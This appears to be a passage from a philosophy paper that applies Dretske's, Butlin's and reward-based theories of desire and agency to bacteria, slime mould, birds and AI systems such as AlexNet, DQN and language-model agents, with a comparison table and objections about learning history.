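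Pober's theory allows for this distinction. He separates expectations computed by the reward system, like Homer's when his mouth watered at the frogs' legs, from ordinary beliefs about what will be rewarding, like Marge's belief that she would hate them. Only the first kind are desires. An agent that infers from its context that the second tool gives more reward seems to have an expectation closer to Marge's.

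Experimenters could look for reward-based learning that goes beyond inference by running the test with red and blue tokens after the agent has made many calls. If the agent kept using the red tool for a while despite knowing that red tokens were worthless, past results would have changed its behaviour in a way that inference alone does not explain. This persistence would also lower its score on outcome revaluation. The same behaviour can therefore count in the agent's favour under a theory that requires reward-based learning and against it under a test that favours immediate adjustment.

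Butlin's account is more permissive here. He says that a chatbot built on a language model could take instrumental actions if it could predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the resulting states of the conversation, and choose its reply accordingly. An agent that fetches a password because the record shows that a file will not open without one does something similar. Whether it also has the required history depends on how its developers trained it.

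### Ranking programs above bacteria

Here are the verdicts that the theories give, with a question mark where the evidence or the application is uncertain.

| System | Dretske's conditions | Butlin's account | Reward theories of desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird that learned to eat red pellets | Yes | Yes (?) | Yes |
| *E. coli* in a gradient | No | No | No |
| Slime mould choosing between two arms | (?) | No (?) | (?) |
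| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| CoinRun policy after training | Yes | Yes | No |
| DQN during training | Yes | Yes | Yes (?) |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Depends on its training | (?) |

An image classifier therefore does better than a bacterium on Dretske's conditions, and an Atari-playing program does better than a bacterium on every account discussed here. Dretske would have resisted this result. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

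Many people will think something has gone wrong if a game-playing program comes closer to wanting than a living cell does, probably in part because a bacterium, unlike the program, is alive and has to keep itself going. But self-maintenance is a separate property, and a theory of desire need not track it. Dretske and Schroeder were trying to explain thought and desire in animals and people, so their theories were not designed to favour machines.

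But Butlin cannot dismiss such reactions altogether, because he says it would be some evidence for his account if it counted most animals as agents and most other organisms as non-agents. If ordinary judgements about bacteria and plants can support the account, ordinary judgements about Atari programs should be able to count against it. The judgements about Atari programs are perhaps less reliable, because people have had much less experience with such programs.

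The more serious difficulty is that these theories can classify systems differently even when they behave identically. Butlin's account treats an agent differently from a perfect copy of it, and Schroeder's treats a network differently once its engineers freeze it. A system's learning history helps explain how it came to have its dispositions, and its capacity to learn helps predict how they will change. But the newborn and the woman who took the drug suggest that neither is necessary for wanting something now.

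Learning from reward does not seem sufficient either. The agent in the hallway needs to store only three numbers, its estimates for going left, going right and opening the box. It learns from reward and comes to prefer a step because of what it leads to, so it is an agent by Butlin's definition. Butlin claims to describe only the most minimal kind of agency, and may accept this result. It is a bigger problem for a theory of desire, since few people would say that the three-number program wants what is in the box. A reward theorist can reply that the program has no real representation of the box or its contents. But then a rat differs from the program mainly in how richly it represents the world, since both learn from reward.
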